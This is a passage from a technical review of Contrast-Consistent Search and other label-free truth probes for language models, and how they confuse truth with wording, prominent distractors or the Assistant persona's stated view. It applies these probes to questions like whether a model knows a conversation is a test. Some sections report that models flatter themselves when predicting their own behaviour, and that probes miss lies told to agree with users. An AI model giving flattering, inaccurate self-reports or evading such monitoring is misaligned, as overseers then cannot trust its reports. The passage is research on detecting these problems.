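CCS can easily confuse truth with wording. The feature "the answer word matches the wording" is present when "Yes" follows an affirmative statement or "No" follows a negated one. Like truth, it is present in exactly one text in each contrast pair, so it satisfies the consistency requirement. Subtracting the averages does not remove it, and on this list it picks out the same texts as truth. If a share p of the affirmative statements is true and each also appears in negated form, the correlation between truth and wording is 2p − 1, which is 0.8 at p = 0.9.

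A list of affirmative statements, some true and some false, has the opposite weakness. The probe never meets a "not", so it may learn to ignore the word. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. They approximated the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ q t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and q is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Along the general truth direction t_G, true statements lie on the same side whatever their wording. Along t_P the sides swap when the statement contains "not". Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions with labels, on six topics such as the locations of cities and the symbols of elements.

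With affirmative statements only, q is always 1 and a probe learns the sum t_G + t_P. On a negated statement, its score depends on

(t_G + t_P) · τ (t_G − t_P) = τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

so it gets negated statements right only if t_G is the longer of the two vectors. If t_P is longer, it gets them systematically wrong.

Both cases occur within a single network. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained labelled probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied in a similar model, each accounted for about a third.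 In the middle layers, t_G became dominant and the probes also worked on negated statements. The shared subspace of truth and polarity therefore appears to be a stage in the computation.

Some models may not get past that stage as reliably. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports two base models (models without chat training) in which a probe trained on simple statements separated true negated statements from false ones but swapped the two. The probe tracked whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not".

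A usable set therefore needs true and false items in both wordings, with and without "not", in equal numbers. Whether an item is true, whether it contains "not", and whether it would be true with any "not" removed are then uncorrelated across the set, so they can show up as separate directions. Schouten and Bloem used this balance to separate the three without labels. Balance does not ensure that CCS finds the truth direction, since all three can satisfy its loss.

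One of the rivals, "the answer word matches the wording", is easy to remove. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which removes salient features that differ between clusters. Here the investigator already knows which statements contain "not" and can subtract the averages separately for affirmative and negated statements. The answer word matches the wording when it is "Yes" for an affirmative statement or "No" for a negated one, so within each group this feature depends only on the answer word, and the subtraction removes it. This works only if each group has both true and false items. If all the affirmative statements are true, the subtraction also removes the truth term from that group.

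### Polarity-Aware CCS

Balancing the set reduces the confusion with polarity, and a further check can show whether any remains. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* introduces Polarity-Aware CCS, which fits the usual probe and then tests whether its outputs are consistent across a statement and its opposite. The paper applies this to pairs of harmful and safe claims, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

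Each statement appears with "Yes" and with "No", which gives four outputs per pair. Call them s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. A coherent probe should treat accepting one statement like rejecting the other, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. The first metric, polar consistency, is

PC = ½ [(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

It is small and positive for a coherent probe and negative when the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts favour different statements. It is also near zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so it needs a companion. The contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

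CI = s⁺ h⁺ + s⁻ h⁻

If the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful statement 0.14 with "Yes" and 0.86 with "No", the index is about 0.20. If "Yes" scores higher for both statements, with 0.85 against 0.15 for the safe one and 0.88 against 0.12 for the harmful one, the index is about 0.77.

The experiments cover 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset has 622 pairs, some rephrasings and some negations. Another has 1,250 statements in pairs that differ only by "not", which appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. Because these rates are close, a probe that only detected "not" would separate harmful from safe statements at about the rate of chance. A control dataset replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

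In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. In the larger models, polar consistency differed by only 0.030 on average between the two main datasets, and the contradiction index by 0.073. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed these measures by 0.274 and 0.322, respectively, so the probes were evidently responding to the negation. The separation was modest, though, since the median contradiction index corresponding to 75% accuracy was 0.41, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.5.

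These results concern harm, and people both disapprove of most of the harmful statements and think them false, so the probe could be tracking either judgment. The two metrics are easy to apply to "Company A made you" and "Company A did not make you". The answer words are harder to reuse, because "No" after a negated statement is ambiguous in English. "Company A did not make you. No." can reject the statement or agree with it. Using "True" and "False" as the answers avoids this ambiguity.

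### Many propositions in one context

The simplest design keeps the context fixed and varies the proposition. Every text has the same opening and layout, so the method cannot confuse a difference between conversations with a difference in truth. This design suits facts that stay the same across conversations, such as who made the model and how it was trained.

An investigator can balance true and false statements without knowing which are which. Suppose exactly one of two companies made the model. For each company, the investigator writes one statement that it made the model and one that it did not. Whichever company made it, one affirmative statement is true and the other false, and the same holds for the negated statements. For CCS, balance depends on the share of statements the network represents as true, so the set stays balanced even if the network represents the wrong one of the two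 companies as its maker. The set loses its balance if the network represents a third company as its maker, because both affirmative statements are then false by that representation and both negated ones true.

With more than two candidates, negated statements are true more often than affirmative ones. For example, if there are four candidate makers, one of the four affirmative statements is true, compared with three of the four negated ones.

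The main objection is that there are few facts to use. The false alternatives may also differ from the true ones in ways other than truth. For instance, a company that makes well-known chatbots fits a sentence about a chatbot better than a car manufacturer does, whether or not it made the chatbot in question.

### One proposition across many contexts

The reverse design keeps the proposition fixed and varies what comes before it. "This conversation is a test" can follow a thousand different conversations, which provides enough examples, and it is true after some and false after others. This design is the natural choice for facts about the present situation, and it also suits facts about deployment, which can change with the operator's instructions. It is of little use for propositions about who made the model, since a different context changes only what the model has been told about its maker.

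The investigator controls how many of the conversations are tests, but not how many the network represents as tests. If the network represents 99% of them as real use, the variance of the truth term is 0.04, and CCS will still divide the conversations into two groups. Adding "This conversation is not a test" to each conversation restores the variance but makes truth coincide almost entirely with wording. Canavan and colleagues' experiment with 99% safe commands resembles this situation, and the results were poor.

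Long contexts also pose a technical problem. Bürger and colleagues found that the squared projection onto the truth direction shrinks as a statement gets longer. They corrected for this by multiplying the projection by the square root of the number of tokens, and wrote that much longer texts would probably need a better correction. A probe applied to conversations of very different lengths might therefore sort them partly by length.

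### Fitting on general facts

Researchers can also fit a direction on ordinary facts about cities and animals, of which there are thousands, and then apply it to propositions about the model. They can balance the fitting set in every respect and use the same facts to determine which end of the direction corresponds to true. The list of self-relevant propositions can be short and entirely true because it isn't used in the fitting.

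The investigator must still choose which averages to subtract from the self-relevant items. Subtracting those items' own averages brings back the problem with all-true lists. Subtracting the averages from the general facts assumes that "Yes" and "No" have the same effect after a sentence about the model as after a sentence about Paris. If w differs between the two kinds of sentence, every self-relevant answer shifts in the same direction. A chat model that has learned to answer "No" to many questions about itself might well show this shift. Bürger and colleagues found that even plain statements need different thresholds for different types.

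Most studies of transfer would not reveal this because they report AUROC, which does not change when all the scores shift together. An investigator trying to read a single fact also needs the threshold. Comparing the scores for "Company A made you" and "Company B made you" helps, because a shift common to both cancels.

### How far truth directions carry over

The design also assumes that the direction generalizes to statements about the model itself. Most of the evidence for this comes from labelled probes, and none of the experiments below includes such statements.

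CCS transfers fairly well between topics. Bürger and colleagues trained it on affirmative statements paired with their negations, using all but one topic, and tested it on the remaining topic. It was 82.3% accurate, compared with 94.5% for a logistic regression probe trained with labels. Its accuracy also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points against 0.7 for the probe. On statements joined by "and" or "or", CCS and the probe were almost equally accurate, at 69.7% and 70.2%.

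Whether a probe transfers from affirmative to negated statements depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on labelled affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negation, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
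| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models. The trend is clear, although their threshold for success is low and they used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equal in the chat version, so a later layer might have given better results. On the same model, probes trained on simple statements also worked on "and" and "or" statements and on exam and trivia questions.

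Other work finds much less transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for correct answers have nearly unrelated directions on different tasks, and that training on all the other tasks together does not fix the poor transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in small models, where a direction from school science questions transferred to other exam questions but not to TruthfulQA.

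Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that the usual measure of the angle between two probes gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary. When they weighted dimensions by their variance, the angle predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the usual measure. Near-orthogonal probes may therefore have more in common than they appear to. This doesn't explain the cases where transfer was tested directly and failed, but those mostly involve answers to benchmark questions, and "Company A made you" looks more like the short statements on which transfer succeeds.

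Ying and colleagues also found that probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but were close to guessing (AUROC about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user or when the prompt told it to play a dishonest person. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected lies told to agree with a user better in the base version of the 70B model (0.74) than in the chat version (0.62), so later training seems to have moved the representation of these lies further from that of other falsehoods. The same training shapes what a chat model says about itself, so a direction fitted on statements about cities could fail in a similar way on statements about the model. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, but that requires labels for the difficult kinds.

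The general facts and the self-relevant propositions should also appear in the same template, because the truth direction can depend on how a statement is presented. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements after "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions for these two forms were almost orthogonal, while directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned.

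### A worked set of eight

In this example, a model made by Company A, with training data ending in 2025, is running on a bank's website. The operator's instructions mention the bank, so the network's input includes information about where it is running.

| | Proposition | Subject | Wording | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A made you. | Maker | Affirmative | True |
| 2 | Company B made you. | Maker | Affirmative | False |
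| 3 | Company B did not make you. | Maker | Negated | True |
| 4 | Company A did not make you. | Maker | Negated | False |
| 5 | Your training data ends in 2025. | Training | Affirmative | True |
| 6 | Your training data ends in 2021. | Training | Affirmative | False |
| 7 | You do not run on a hospital's website. | Deployment | Negated | True |
| 8 | You do not run on a bank's website. | Deployment | Negated | False |

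Each proposition follows the question "Is this statement true or false?" and appears once with the answer "True" and once with "False", which makes sixteen texts. Half the propositions are true, both overall and within each wording, so the investigator can subtract averages separately for affirmative and negated statements without removing the truth term. If the network represents Company B as its maker, items 1 to 4 all change truth value, and half the propositions in each wording are still true. If it represents Company C as its maker, items 1 and 2 are both false and items 3 and 4 are both true, and the correlation between truth and affirmative wording falls from 0 to −0.5.

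The maker items also allow a check that needs no labels. Suppose the probe scores item 1 above item 2. If it is tracking truth, it should also score item 3 above item 4. If it associates Company A with chatbots and ignores "not", it will score item 4 above item 3. The training and deployment items lack this check because each appears in only one wording. Giving them all four versions would bring the set to twelve propositions. That is still far too few for fitting a direction, so the investigator would fit it on general facts in the same template and then apply it to this set.

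## Checking which feature the probe has found

If a probe fitted without labels on balanced propositions reaches a low loss, it has evidently found something that differs between the two halves of each contrast pair, but this need not be truth. Farquhar and colleagues argue that CCS and similar methods find the most salient feature, meaning the one that stands out most strongly in the activations. They support this with two theorems and five experiments.

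### What a low loss leaves open

Take any rule h that sorts the questions into two groups, labelled 1 and 0. The rule might be whether the correct answer is "Yes", whether the question mentions an animal, or how a coin landed. Whatever the rule, there is a probe with a CCS loss of zero whose answers follow it exactly. To prove this, Farquhar and colleagues simply write the probe down:

p⁺ = h(q)

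p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

Putting these values into the loss, with h short for h(q), gives

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

L_confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

p̃(q) = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The confidence loss vanishes because h is always 0 or 1, so the smaller of h and 1 − h is 0.

A more general theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. It shows that truth has no advantage among these imperfect probes either, at least under the symmetric confidence loss. For any probe and any rule g, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss and gives answers that follow g. This second probe keeps the original outputs on questions where the original probe already agrees with g, and replaces each output p with 1 − p on the others. As with reversing a whole probe, this replacement changes the answers but not the loss.

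The theorems show that these probes exist as assignments of numbers to texts, but not that a linear probe can compute them from the activations or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues make this point, and add that the outcome of training may depend on the prompt, the optimiser and the model. Restricting the search to linear probes helps little when the dataset is small, since some direction will then fit almost any sorting of the training pairs. Testing on held-out questions would expose a probe that had fit a random sorting, but not one that had learned to detect animals, since new questions mention animals too.

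### Random words and the opinions of Alice

Experiments are therefore needed to determine which feature training finds. Farquhar and colleagues ran most of theirs on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022. They trained each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run.

In the simplest experiment, the network read each film review in two texts, one claiming that the review's sentiment was "positive" and the other that it was "negative". The experimenters added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The top principal component and k-means, a standard algorithm for dividing data into clusters, both sorted the pairs by the added word. CCS gave different results from different starting points, and many runs separated "Banana" from "Shed"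 perfectly.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers an explanation of how this can happen even though the added word is the same in both halves of a pair and CCS needs something that differs. Let s be 1 if the text ends its claim with "positive" and −1 if it uses "negative", and let d be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". There is evidence that language models can represent a combination of two features along its own direction, and the product s·d is one such combination. Within a pair, d stays the same and s changes sign, so s·d changes sign, as truth does. Subtracting the group averages doesn't remove s·d, because each word appears in half of the "positive" texts, so s·d averages zero over them.

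The same mechanism would work for any property that varies between conversations, such as length or language. An investigator who fits CCS to "This conversation is a test" across a thousand conversations could get a probe that detects long conversations, even though both halves of every pair are equally long.

The distraction doesn't always work. When the task was to identify the topic of an encyclopedia entry, the correct answer remained the more prominent feature in Chinchilla, and the principal component still corresponded to it. The distraction was also less effective on an instruction-tuned version of T5.

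In a more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It also included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the reviews' actual sentiment, and the CCS runs no longer split into two groups. The instruction-trained T5 showed a similar pattern, but only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

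Farquhar and colleagues caution in a footnote that the CCS probe may only detect whether the answer word matches the word in the sentence about Alice, rather than what a character believes. A prompt in which Alice walks out of the cinema halfway through would help to separate these explanations, since it contains neither word. The same ambiguity arises when the operator's instructions contain the phrase "customer support" and the investigator tests the proposition "You are deployed in customer support".

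The next experiment avoids this problem. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. These examples were the same every time, and Alice had not yet answered the final question. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting point, but almost half predicted that she would get the companies wrong, while the rest gave the true topic. The principal component and k-means mostly gave the true topic.

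*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports a failure to reproduce this last result on three smaller models. In Mistral-7B, no CCS probe picked up Alice's answers, although the model itself often gave them. Its accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt described her dislike of them, while the top principal component was 100% accurate on the same questions. A label-free method therefore recovered the right answer while the model was giving Alice's wrong one, as an investigator would hope. The paper suggests that Mistral-7B is too small to represent Alice's opinion as cleanly as Chinchilla does. If so, today's much larger models probably behave more like Chinchilla.

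### The wording of the prompt

Unlike the inserted word "Banana", the choice of prompt is part of any real use of these methods. Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA. The first only asked whether an answer was true, the second added instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed those instructions and the answers to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave the worst accuracy, especially for the principal component and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models.

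*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports a replication with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another collection of true and false statements. This replication helps show what the prompt changes.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Top principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Labelled probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The paper interprets this to mean that the prompt affects what kind of knowledge the model simulates. The bottom row suggests a simpler explanation. Labelled probes identify the truth equally well under all three prompts, so the information was apparently present each time and the instructions made it more prominent. Either way, an investigator who tries only one prompt may miss something that the network represents clearly.

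We can't score prompts on self-relevant propositions to find the best one, because those propositions have no labels. The statements in CommonClaim are labeled, so we can see that the professor prompt helps there.

### Why different methods find the same thing

In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with the top principal component question by question. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and the principal component agreed more often than this calculation predicts. The comparison is weak, because any two decent methods will both get the easier questions right. But it fits Scott Emmons's conclusion that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs, not the loss function.

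The agreement has a mathematical explanation, which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* sets out. Let X and Y be the positions of the centred "Yes" and "No" vectors along some direction. Since both average zero,

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The principal component maximises the left side. On the right, the first two terms are large when the vectors lie far from zero, which the confidence loss rewards. The last term is large when the two halves lie on opposite sides, which the consistency loss rewards. So the two methods optimise for nearly the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues take the agreement between these differently motivated methods as a sign that future methods may behave similarly, but this derivation weakens that inference. A method based on some other property of knowledge might still do better.

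Schouten and Bloem directly measured how strongly salience influences the directions a probe finds. On film reviews, they compared the fitted directions with the first principal component of the activations, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was above 0.5 when they used the confidence loss alone, whereas the directions fitted with only the consistency loss were nearly at right angles to the leading components.

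CCS also does not find just one direction. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports an experiment that fits CCS twenty times, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On questions the models could answer well, accuracy dropped only slightly. These directions may not represent twenty different features, however. Burns replied that if true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different planes will pass between them, and the probes may all give the same answers. In support of this, removing a single direction, the difference between the averages of true and false texts, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%.

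The same article contains two warnings about scores. Untrained random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. On held-out questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything (0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2). Probes with losses this high often rated both halves of a pair true, or both false, but still got many questions right because accuracy depends only on which half scores higher.

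The Google DeepMind researchers who ran the Alice experiments had wanted to build a deception detector with CCS but became pessimistic. In a poll among themselves in December 2023, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful for alignment, and about 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They also reported a failed attempt to show that CCS could recover the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, which produced only inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

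### Salience tests on Llama 3.1

Canavan and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with more natural distractors and a wider range of methods. They gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked whether the first solution was more correct than the second. In each version of the dataset, they added one extra feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair.

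| Extra feature | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor says the answer is the one in this solution | Down by more than 10 points |
| Additional exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points of the original |
| Past or future tense in place of the present | Within 2 points of the original |

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that this order arises because a professor's endorsement is more salient to the network than punctuation, and punctuation more salient than tense, but they did not measure salience separately. The order is worrying for anyone studying self-relevant propositions, because the text around them is full of claims by people and companies about what the model is.

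Another experiment used politicians' statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. The prompt clearly stated whether the question was about correctness or leaning. Every method agreed better with the political labels when the question was about political leaning, but all except ensembles of principal components also did so when it was about factual correctness. In a similar test, the question was whether an online comment was sexually explicit, and all but one of the methods tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

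An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many politicians' claims are true, in which case the methods would find political leaning instead. This objection doesn't apply to the maths problems, where the same methods did better without the professor, but it does matter for propositions about the model. If the network has no information about where it is running, a label-free probe will still split the data, but along some other feature.

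A probe's confidence scores do not show whether it has found the intended feature. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences among the maths solutions. A method that scored both kinds of statement in the same way would get 50%, and an ideal method would get close to 100%. No method that worked without labels for the task itself reached 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

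### Removing or outvoting the salient feature

The most direct remedy is to find the distracting features and subtract them. Cluster normalisation does this by averaging the two vectors of each contrast pair, clustering these averages, and then centring and rescaling the "Yes" and "No" vectors separately within each cluster. Averaging a pair cancels everything that changes sign between its halves, including truth, so the clusters can only reflect what the halves share, such as the word "Banana". Within the "Banana" cluster, the troublesome product s·d equals s, so centring removes it along with the answer word.

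*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* gives these results for film reviews on Mistral-7B:

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary centring (%) | Cluster normalisation (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

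The gains are large in three of the four rows. But cluster normalisation made no difference to the effect of prompt wording. Canavan and colleagues also found no appreciable benefit on the maths problems with the professor, possibly because the professor's answer is a different number each time, whereas Alice's opinion is always one of two words, which form clean clusters.

The method also needs both true and false items in every cluster, and with forty propositions about a model, some clusters would probably be all true. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that an unequal mix can make CCS fail even without clusters. Nor can the method remove the Assistant's stated view. Like truth, that view favours one half of each pair over the other, so it cancels in the average and leaves no cluster to find. The paper that proposes the method acknowledges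 that it does not separate knowledge from simulated knowledge.

Ensembles take the opposite approach and use many features. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 random probes or principal components in a weighted vote. In one version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the existing ensemble on more than half the examples. In another, they weighted each probe by how well it did on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods to favour factual correctness over political leaning when the prompt specified it, but they still picked up toxicity in the experiment with online comments. A consensus vote can also fail if most of the probes respond to the same distractor.

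Training can also include labelled easy questions, as in the hybrid method that adds a labelled loss on number comparisons to the CCS loss. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles and hybrids sometimes beat the older methods but do not reliably overcome the problem. For self-relevant propositions, easy questions could steer a probe away from punctuation or sentiment. They are much less likely to steer it away from the Assistant's view, because that view also matches the labels on number comparisons.

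### Truth directions respond to context

Even a direction that tracks truth gives different readings for the same sentence in different contexts. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues studied this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), using pairs of sentences in which a premise bears on a hypothesis. For example, the premise might be that December is during the winter in New York, and the hypothesis that New York has its shortest days in June. They measured the probe's probability for the hypothesis with the premise before it, with no premise, and with the premise negated, replaced by an unrelated one, or scrambled into random characters. They tested versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

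Schouten and colleagues trained a label-free probe, a variant of CCS, on texts with premises, and relevant premises strongly affected its output. On school science questions in Llama-2-7b, the probe gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.86 after a premise that supported them and 0.18 after one that contradicted them. This is reasonable, since a reader should take the premise into account.

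Irrelevant premises also had an effect, which is a more serious problem. For probes trained without premises, an unrelated or scrambled premise often changed the probability about as much as the real one did. Training on texts with premises reduced the problem, but for the CCS variant, scrambled premises still had 56% of the effect of the real ones, and unrelated premises had 67%.

Text that follows the answer can have a similar effect. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes adding a phrase such as "That's right!" to the end of each text. In the last layer of GPT-J, this sometimes made CCS much less accurate, though labelled probes still worked. CCS was more robust eight layers earlier.

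Schouten and colleagues also asked whether the network treats a premise as true because the text asserts it or only if the network already represents it as true. In the later layers of OLMo, the instruction-trained version was more inclined to accept what the text asserted, even against its own evaluation. When they shifted the representation of a premise along the truth direction in Llama-2-13b, the probability of hypotheses that followed from the premise fell by around ten percentage points, so the direction seems to play a part in the network's inferences.

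These models are small and old, but the result also matters for propositions about a model's own situation. If the operator's instructions state that the model is serving real customers, a truth direction may classify "This conversation is a test" as false because the instructions imply that it is. That reading would correctly describe what the network represents given that text, but it would not show whether the network had detected anything suspicious about the conversation. An unrelated paragraph in the instructions might have shifted the reading just as much.

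### Checks for a self-relevant probe

The table applies these lessons to a probe for "This conversation is a test". The same checks, with small changes, work for other self-relevant propositions.

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random probes | Score several hundred untrained directions on the same items, with the same rule for choosing the sign | The fitted probe scores within their range |
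| Planted distractor | Add one of two irrelevant words to each conversation at random and fit the probe again | The new probe sorts conversations by the word |
| Several seeds | Fit from 30 or more starting points and compare the answers item by item | Different runs give different answers |
| Several prompts | Reword the proposition, and put an unrelated paragraph before it | The answers change |
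| Rival features | Score the probe against layout, length, topic, sentiment, matching words and the Assistant's own reply | A rival predicts the probe's answers well |

Agreement between seeds is the easiest check for a probe to pass when it has found the wrong feature. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion, the CCS runs on Chinchilla were fairly consistent with one another but wrong about the reviews. A closed-form method such as Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem has no seeds to compare, so its stability is not evidence of which feature it has found.

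Planted distractors are more informative when they vary in strength. The feature the probe originally found is fairly prominent if only a professor's endorsement can displace it, but probably weak if a change of tense is enough.

The comparison with rival features needs items that those features would label differently. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 held-out conversations, and in 900 of them the layout matches the purpose, so tests look like benchmark questions and real requests look like ordinary chat. A probe that detects only the layout will classify those 900 correctly and the other 100 incorrectly, giving it 90% accuracy overall. The investigator should therefore score the 100 separately and write more of them if necessary.

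A wrong answer on those 100 conversations still has two explanations. The probe may be detecting only the layout, or the network may represent the conversation as a test because of its layout and the probe may be detecting this correctly. To separate them, the investigator can keep the layout fixed and change some other sign of a test, such as an implausible detail in the scenario. A probe that detects only the layout will give the same answer as before.

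## Telling the persona's stated view from the network's knowledge

The Assistant's stated view is the hardest of these rival features to rule out. Well-chosen test items can expose a probe that detects layout or length, but one that detects what the Assistant would say passes nearly all the tests that a truth probe passes, because the Assistant's view is consistent under negation and correct on general facts.

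Sorting questions by the Assistant's view can satisfy the CCS loss, and that view is a more serious candidate than most for what CCS finds, because a chat model has to compute it to answer.

Training may make the Assistant's stated view a better fit for CCS than the network's other evidence. Suppose developers have trained the Assistant to give the same firm answer to a question about itself every time, while the network's other evidence on the question is mixed. A probe that follows the Assistant might output 0.98 and 0.02 for the two halves of a pair, and one that follows the other evidence might output 0.85 and 0.15. Each probe's outputs sum to 1, so both have zero consistency loss. The confidence loss is 0.02² = 0.0004 for the first probe and 0.15² = 0.0225 for the second, so CCS would select the first.

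### Where the Assistant's self-description comes from

The Assistant's statements about its own behaviour seem mostly not to draw on what the network represents about itself, so confusing the two could do harm. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations and asked each model to predict its own results. In one evaluation, a model had to predict, for each of many exam subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The table shows how well several kinds of prediction correlated with a model's actual behaviour.

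| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its own past results | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

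Asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. A model's predictions also fit other models (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as they fit the model that made them (0.27). Yet models often had distinctive behavior to predict. In the tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to about 97% of the measurable variation was specific to the model. Large frontier models did not make detectably better predictions than small ones.

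The one clear effect of asking in the second person was to make the answers more flattering. In the evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The Assistant's view of its own conduct therefore looks like a general theory of AI assistants, biased in its own favour.

These experiments cover what models say, but a network could represent more than that. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason it might not. How often a model gives in to pushback depends on its behavior across thousands of conversations, and no single run of the network needs to represent that rate. If so, a probe for "You often give in to pushback" would find the general theory because the network would represent nothing more specific. The name of the company that made the model is different because a developer can train the model on it directly.

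In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced some of the Assistant's stock phrases to models' training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" does not occur in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens used to pretrain the Pythia models. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection that includes some chatbot transcripts. It occurs 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations used to fine-tune the open model OLMo 2, and 4,907 times per billion in the data for its preference training, where the model learns which of two replies people prefer.

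The model's behaviour changed at the same point. OLMo 2 referred to itself in the first person as an AI in 1.8% of its continuations after four trillion tokens of pretraining, and in 31.1% after fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations. When Šekrst gave the finished model the same prompts without the usual chat formatting, the rate fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. The self-description therefore depends heavily on formatting that marks the speaker as the Assistant.

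The people who compare replies during this training see only text, not the network's internal states, so they would reward a false statement about those states as readily as a true one. Šekrst proposes that a report is evidence of a state only if the state helped produce the report, and adds that tracing a phrase to its source does not prove that no such state contributed. The models in the study have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and developers train current assistants for much longer. More training of this kind would probably make the Assistant's view more uniform, and so easier for a label-free method to find by mistake.

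### Burns's proposal: list the candidates and choose among them

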